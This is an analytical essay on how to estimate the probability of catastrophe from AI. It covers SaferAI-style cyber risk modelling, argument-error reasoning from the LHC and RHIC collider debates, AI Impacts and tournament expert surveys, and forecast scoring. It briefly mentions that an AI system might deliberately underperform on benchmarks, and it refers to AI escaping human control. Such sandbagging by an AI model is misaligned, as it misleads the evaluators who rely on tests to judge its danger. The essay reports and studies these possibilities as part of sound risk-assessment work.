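Risk modellers have recently developed more formal versions of this method, mostly for the misuse of existing AI systems. Murray and colleagues, who work with the organisation SaferAI, have tested theirs most thoroughly on cyberattacks. They begin with scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, target and attack. There are 560 possible combinations, so they use past incidents and security experts' advice to choose a small number.

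One method starts with an estimate of the damage in each scenario without AI. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would be $60 million a year, and the extra $40 million would be due to AI.

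To estimate the effect of an AI model, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would complete one step of the attack, such as writing the malware. Once the experts have done this for about five levels of difficulty, anyone can use a new model's benchmark result to look up an estimate.

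The experts follow a set procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, along with their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss their reasons together and can revise their answers. A computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges and calculates the damage each time. The result is a range of possible losses, which a regulator could compare with a limit set in advance.

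This takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. In a small test of the process, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three.

The method would be much harder to use for superintelligence. Criminals attacked computer networks long before they had AI, so past records can be used to estimate the damage without it. There is no such baseline for an AI system that escapes human control. Murray and colleagues also look only 12 months ahead, and argue that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk in that time, but any catastrophe caused by a superintelligence would be entirely new.

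Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in this kind of modelling. One is that models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many of their estimates are probably lower bounds. Analysts can use a lower bound to compare safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe. Cybersecurity analysts have a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but according to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for loss of control.

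Correlation is a problem here too. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most modellers assume that all the quantities are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. This assumption would be much worse for a superintelligence, which by definition would outperform people in nearly every field. The abilities that helped it at one step would probably help it at all the others, much as in the fully correlated example, where assuming independence would cut the estimate from 36.5% to 12.5%.

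Researchers can run benchmarks on existing models, but they cannot test a superintelligence before someone builds one. Even then, the results might be misleading, because an AI system may deliberately perform badly on a test. Murray and colleagues warn that this would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

The workshop participants did not agree on how to check whether a risk model is right. Flood insurers can compare their predictions with records of floods. For misuse of AI, researchers can at least test individual steps, for example by measuring how much further novice hackers get with an AI model than without one. For a permanent loss of human control, comparing the prediction with the outcome would come too late to be useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking how much the answer changes when the inputs change, but a risk model can give stable answers and still be wrong.

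They also recommend building several models with different assumptions, because the same safeguard may reduce the damage most in each model even if their estimates of the total differ. Similarly, halving the probability of any one step in Carlsmith's chain, with the others unchanged, halves the risk whether the total was 1% or 40%. People who disagree about the total can therefore still compare two safety measures, though they would need the total to decide how much either is worth.

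## What if the argument behind an estimate is wrong?

Suppose a team of physicists calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. A reader who trusts the team still has reason to doubt that figure, because even excellent physicists make more than one mistake in a billion calculations. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound.

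If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. The team's estimate of one in a billion is only P(X|A). Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then 1 in 100,000, and the first adds almost nothing. The reader's estimate is 10,000 times the team's, and it would be almost the same if the team had called the disaster impossible.

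Doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because a flaw could have made the team's figure too high by at most one in a billion but too low by far more. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain should lower the estimated risk.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong. In their example, the argument behind a risk estimate of one in a billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Their method raises the estimate to about one in a million. A reader who thinks the method is 90% likely to be mistaken should still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

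### Errors outside the stated range

Scientists usually report uncertainty about a model's parameters, the numbers that go into it. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers can repeat the calculation with a range of values for its position and speed. Murray and colleagues do much the same for cyberattacks. But each set of calculations uses a single model, so it doesn't show what happens if that model is wrong.

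Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which heat passes through it that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper figure. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive decay, a source of heat then unknown, so choosing the temperatures more carefully would not have corrected it.

Kelvin's mistake was in the theory, the general scientific knowledge behind an estimate. An argument can also fail in its model, which applies the theory to a particular case. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. The third possibility is a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece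 of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all good enough for the purpose. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

### How often scientific arguments fail

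Nobody has reliable figures on how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues used error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. The researchers who counted these retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong.

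These rates are only a rough guide to how reliable a physics paper is. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but journals also miss many flawed papers. Most of the errors in the Nature and British Medical Journal sample were rounding and copying errors, which often leave a paper's conclusion intact.

The formula works only if "flawed" means the same thing in both factors of the second term. If it includes every misprint, P(not A) might well be 11%, but a misprint in a safety report hardly makes a catastrophe more likely. If it includes only errors serious enough to leave the safety question open, a 1% risk of catastrophe given a flaw may be reasonable, but 11% is far too high for the chance of such an error. Neither definition justifies multiplying 11% by 1% to get a risk of about 1 in 900.

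Some estimates of tiny probabilities can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's point that running a lottery requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. But a lottery company can check its model against a long record of draws.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at very high energies at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before the LHC started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and consume the Earth.

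Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) assessed the danger at CERN's request in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than an LHC collision. By their calculation, the Earth has already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.

This comparison has a weakness, which Ellis and colleagues discussed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. They therefore added other arguments:

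- Black holes this small should vanish almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept although no experiment has detected it directly.
- If they did not vanish, most would carry an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived.
- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either take billions of years to do any harm or grow quickly enough to have visible effects on dense stars, which astronomers do not see.

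Ellis and colleagues concluded that such black holes "present no conceivable danger".

Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments, because each covers a case where an earlier one fails. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so a single misunderstanding about gravity might undermine more than one of them.

The safety case for the LHC had already changed several times. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that in 1999 physicists concluded that no collider would be able to make black holes in the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group based its safety argument on Hawking radiation, and the next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it. Johnson sees signs that the physicists were looking for arguments to support a conclusion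 they had already reached, though he adds that this does not make the collider dangerous.

Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the LHC safety assessment, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. According to Johnson, this was the chance that a particular white dwarf star would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something about white dwarfs is surely much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

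Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety case would have to be. The world then had about 6.5 billion people, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They chose these numbers only as an illustration, but thought it too bold to assume so low a chance without further argument. They did not show that the risk was above the limit.

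### Kent's criticism and the physicists' answers

A similar dispute had arisen over an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which started up near New York in 2000. People mainly feared that it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the rarity of exploding stars to set upper limits on the risk.

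The physicist Adrian Kent thought these limits were much less reassuring than the two groups had claimed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), he multiplied them by the world's population of 6 billion. One group's main limit, 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life, allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit allows up to 60,000. In an earlier draft, that group had set this limit at about 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". For comparison, Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that US regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

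Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. But he held that the upper limit on the risk was reassuring enough on its own only if people would accept the experiment knowing that the risk was that high. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also questioned the assumptions behind the limits. RHIC collides gold nuclei, but the Moon contains very little gold, so the physicists had used collisions involving iron as a substitute. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) points out that if only collisions between gold or similarly heavy nuclei produce dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no limit.

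Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists who had derived the limits, called it "absurd" to multiply them by the world's population. This was a weak answer, since that is the ordinary way to calculate an expected loss. The other group, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gave a better answer in their revised paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They made no judgement about what limit would be acceptable and relied on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, the lumps to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them. The group considered each of these unlikely.

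Jaffe and colleagues also objected to the search for ever more pessimistic assumptions, writing that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They pointed out that the assumptions that undermine the limits from the Moon and stars do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. Someone who rejects those limits still has the theoretical reasons to think the machine is safe. Kent accepted that these reasons might be enough, but said the physicists had originally made a different argument to the public.

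### Argument error in estimates of AI risk

Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of the risk from AI came to about 5%. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that the argument behind it is seriously flawed. If she would put the risk at 1% were the argument flawed, her overall estimate is half of 5% plus half of 1%, or 3%. If she would put it at 10%, her overall estimate is 7.5%. In both cases, a 50% chance of error changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, whereas a 0.1% chance of error multiplied the physicists' figure by 10,000.

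The result is this stable only because 1% and 10% are both fairly close to 5%. Her estimate cannot fall below 2.5%, since she still thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound. But it could rise much further, to 27.5% if she would put the risk at 50% without the argument.

More extreme estimates of AI risk change more when we account for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose someone argues that the risk is one in a million because engineers will always be able to switch a machine off. If there is a 10% chance that this argument is flawed, and a 1% risk if it is, the overall risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the original estimate. Similarly, if someone argues that the risk is 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% risk if it is, the overall risk is about 81%.

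### What to assume if the argument fails

All these results depend on P(X|not A), and nobody has a method for estimating it. Ord and colleagues call it the most difficult part of the formula. Anyone who wants to make an imaginary danger look serious can easily do so by picking a large enough value. Suppose a man claims that a new washing powder will end the world, and chemists tell him that this is impossible. He gives them a 99.9% chance of being right, and puts the risk at 1% if they are wrong. The formula then gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Nearly all of that risk comes from the term containing the 1%, which he made up.

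Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection about dropping a pencil. They answer that if there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel out. This answer works for the pencil and probably for the washing powder. But someone has to judge which dangers are plausible before using the formula, and the formula doesn't help with that judgement.

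The black holes deserved to be taken more seriously than the washing powder, because physicists had shown that some existing theories allowed the LHC to make them. Some defenders of the collider ignored this difference. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the New York Times that there was a minuscule probability that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". He was relying on the fact that quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny chance of happening. Johnson objects that the critics were worried about a specific effect of this machine, not about that general possibility.

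A danger with a specific mechanism may still be very improbable. In *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (Kent 2025), Kent still defends his criticism of the collider assessments, but warns of Pascal's mugging, the problem that tiny chances of enormous losses could dominate every decision. He recommends comparing such a danger with others of similar or greater expected loss before acting on it.

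A reasonable starting point for P(X|not A) is the probability a person would give X without the argument. A flaw in a safety report removes one reason to think an experiment is safe, but usually gives no new reason to think it is dangerous. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that an important part of the safety case for RHIC had ignored the observation selection effect, which also weakens humanity's long survival as evidence. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier analysis's limit of 2 in a billion. This is only one case, but it shows that a serious flaw in a safety argument need not mean greater danger.

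With AI, people disagree about what to believe without the argument. The figures from the historical comparisons range from 0.007% to 25%, though not for exactly the same event. If two readers both give Carlsmith's argument an even chance of being sound, but one uses the lowest of these figures for P(X|not A) and the other uses the highest, their overall estimates will be about 2.5% and 15%.

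## What do experts think, and who counts as one?

Most readers cannot check an argument like Carlsmith's themselves, so they naturally turn to people who know more about AI. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

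Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe Michie's poll and report their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

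| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

The overall mean was 18%, but the group with the highest response rate was also the most worried. Its members had just attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers the mean to about 12%. Even that estimate is reliable only if the 224 Greek researchers who didn't reply think like the 26 who did.

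### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team wrote to everyone they could find who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people responded. Nearly all of them answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

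| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

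The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

The bottom row should not be higher than the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Respondents got their questions at random, and the gap between the means is too large to be a likely accident, so the wording probably caused it. People often find an outcome more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

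AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median answer to the general question about AI advances was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled in about a year, but the mean had risen by only two points. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. The share of respondents who gave a risk of at least 10% was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 for the three extinction questions combined. The 2024 answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

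In other surveys, AI researchers appear less worried. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7%. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The 3% figure is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

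### How much the wording matters

The AI Impacts surveys show that such answers can be inconsistent even on a more familiar subject. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date for every occupation was 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

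The most extreme example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers asked college graduates about extinction risks in two formats. Some graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that its own respondents are unlikely to have made this kind of mistake, because a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good answer to the suspicion that respondents were only rounding up, but it is less convincing if many of them had no settled belief and formed one from whatever the question offered. An answer of 5% looks cautious on a scale from 0 to 100 but enormous next to the lightning figure.

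### The persuasion tournament

People answering a survey spend only a few minutes on it and have no particular reason to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the experts were spread across AI, nuclear war, biology, climate and existential risk in general, so the AI figures come from a fairly small group.

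Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They then read another team's arguments and could revise their answers once more. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve within a few years. They could not do this for questions about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for explaining their reasons persuasively. Predicting other people's opinions well takes some understanding of their arguments, but a participant could do it perfectly and still be wrong about AI.

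The final median forecasts for AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 12% and 2%.

Few people changed their minds much, even though they had months of discussion and were paid for persuading others. If one side had been missing a decisive fact, the other would probably have told them. The organisers' later project, in which sceptics and worried experts debated AI at greater length, also changed few minds. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern outside tournaments, where people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

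Newcomers change their estimates of the risk more readily than experts do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a roughly hour-long Harvard event where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same answer and two lowered it.

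The starting figure of 50% was ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023, although the question was nearly the same. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. Kestin and Soares also added an instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which rules out some of the ways people might avert a disaster.

### The Delphi study

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's reasons anonymously, so they can learn from one another without deferring to the most famous among them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and civil society groups as well as AI researchers, according to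 IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment.

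These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but they refer to a much less severe event. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the cost threshold, according to Carlsmith. A cyberattack could also exceed it without killing anyone or reducing humanity's control over its future, so the study provides almost no evidence about the chance of an existential catastrophe.

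The 24 figures cannot be combined into a total either. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the formula for independent routes would count it twice.

### Who is an expert on something that does not exist?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that no established field covers the relevant expertise. The question involves machine learning, economics, the history of technology, and how governments and companies behave under pressure, and no university department trains people to combine these.

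Machine learning researchers know best how present systems work and how quickly they have improved. Grace and colleagues think this puts these researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess, but concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting and may know little about the non-technical side.

Safety researchers have spent the most time on the question itself. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

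Superforecasters are good at starting from past frequencies and resisting vivid stories. But superintelligence has no past frequencies, and habits that work well for one-year forecasts may work badly for eighty-year ones.

| Group | Outcome | Median | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | Technical knowledge | Many have thought little about the question |
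| Safety and existential-risk specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Familiarity with the arguments | Chose the field because they were worried |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Months of debate | Small group |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Forecasting skill | Little technical knowledge |

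Only the two tournament groups answered the same question at the same time, so the best comparison is between their estimates of 3% and 0.38%, which differ by a factor of eight. Some of the larger gap between 0.38% and 25% exists because the 25% estimate includes disempowerment, and some may be due to AI progress between the two estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, whose predictions it can check later. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Experts may therefore give a lower risk because they doubt that very powerful systems will arrive soon, rather than because they think people could control them. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of AI killing at least 10% of the world's population. Drawing on the panel's work, Bloomberg said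 AI will "probably not" kill everyone but called the odds worryingly high, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

Some experts decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper poll that asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make an estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, seems to belong to more than one of these groups. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a BBC interview in which he said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and also that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem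 unreasonable.

### Who answers, and who chose the field

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the surveys overstate how worried the profession is. Suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and that researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. The true share among the researchers invited would then be about 18%.

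A threefold difference seems unlikely. AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions on extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

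This makes it hard to attribute the 5% to a few committed activists. But it is also hard to treat the figure as expert judgement, because people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave much the same answer as people who had studied it.

Some sceptics choose not to take part in the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions because he thought many of them took the doomers' point of view. Other gaps in the sample bias the results in the opposite direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond than average, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk.

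People who work at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since their employers now publish less research. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that safety teams were overrepresented, and that those who agreed to be interviewed were mostly people with something to say.

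Selection also happens before any survey, when people choose careers. Someone who decided in 2012 that the risk was negligible had no reason to spend the next decade studying it. Safety researchers would therefore give high estimates on average whether the risk was high or low, so their average is weak evidence of how high it is. This selection doesn't weaken their arguments, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on whether the person making it was already worried.

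The same is true of the people who build AI. A researcher who became convinced that the work might kill everyone would have a strong reason to leave, so anyone who stays has a strong reason not to be convinced. Pay and professional pride also make it easier to dismiss the danger. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, even though the profession's median estimate of the chance of something like extinction was 5%. Company employees may also have an interest in exaggerating the danger, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

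We can't work out from any of this how far to adjust the numbers. Halving the safety specialists' 25% and doubling the AI researchers' 10% would reverse their order, and it is hard to find evidence that rules out corrections of that size.

### When averaging helps

Averaging many opinions works well when people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 people guess the height of a tower, and each is typically wrong by 10 metres, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by about 1 metre. But if they all guess from a photograph whose angle makes the tower look 8 metres taller, the average will be about 8 metres too high however many people take part.

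Most cases fall somewhere in between. If each of n people has a typical error of s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

When r is zero, this is s/√n, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. When r is 0.25, it never falls below half of s. A survey of 2,778 researchers would then be no more accurate than the average of four people with independent errors.

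Nobody knows what r is for AI risk, but there are reasons to expect it to be well above zero. AI researchers have worked with the same kinds of systems, read many of the same arguments, and seen each other's published estimates, and none of them has observed a superintelligence. If current systems are a poor guide to future ones, they probably mislead most researchers in the same direction.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey in which the respondents' errors are almost entirely shared. It asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and warns that their answers are not independent judgements because the models have probably absorbed the published polls of experts. Adding the 241 answers to the researchers' would mostly count the researchers twice.

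A large sample can still make the result look precise. With 1,321 answers, the standard error of the 16.2% mean is only about 0.6 percentage points. But the standard error measures only how well the survey captured average opinion among people like those who responded, and that opinion could be far from the truth.

The thousands of survey answers do at least show that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, contrary to the frequent claim that none do. Grace and colleagues also infer from the spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all the experts, that a catastrophe is either certain or implausible. This seems right, although it would be more reassuring if more of the experts had looked for such evidence.

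Averaging across groups still requires deciding who is an expert. The simple average of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters is about 1.7%. Adding the safety specialists, whose question was a little broader, raises it to about 9.5%. Someone who wants a particular answer can get close to it by choosing whom to ask, much as they could by choosing a reference class.

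## Can a track record show whose estimate to trust?

Someone who knows no meteorology can still learn which weather forecaster to trust by comparing their forecasts with the weather. Similarly, a reader who cannot judge the arguments about AI might give most weight to the people who have been most accurate about other things. To do that, she needs a way to score forecasts stated as probabilities.

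### Scoring a probability

The Brier score grades forecasts that can't be marked simply right or wrong, such as a 70% chance of rain. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If it rains, the 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it scores 0.7² = 0.49.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 70% forecast of rain, it is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

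Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely but says 90% to sound decisive worsens her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25.

The Brier and log scores treat rare events differently. Suppose an earthquake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. Under the log score, a forecaster who said zero does slightly better than everyone else until the earthquake happens, and then gets a score of minus infinity.

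### The 38 resolved questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which produced the extinction estimates of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, also included questions with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of those 38 in September 2025.

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

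| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

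By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected about twice as much carbon dioxide capture from the air as superforecasters did, and the actual amount was a small fraction of either forecast. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

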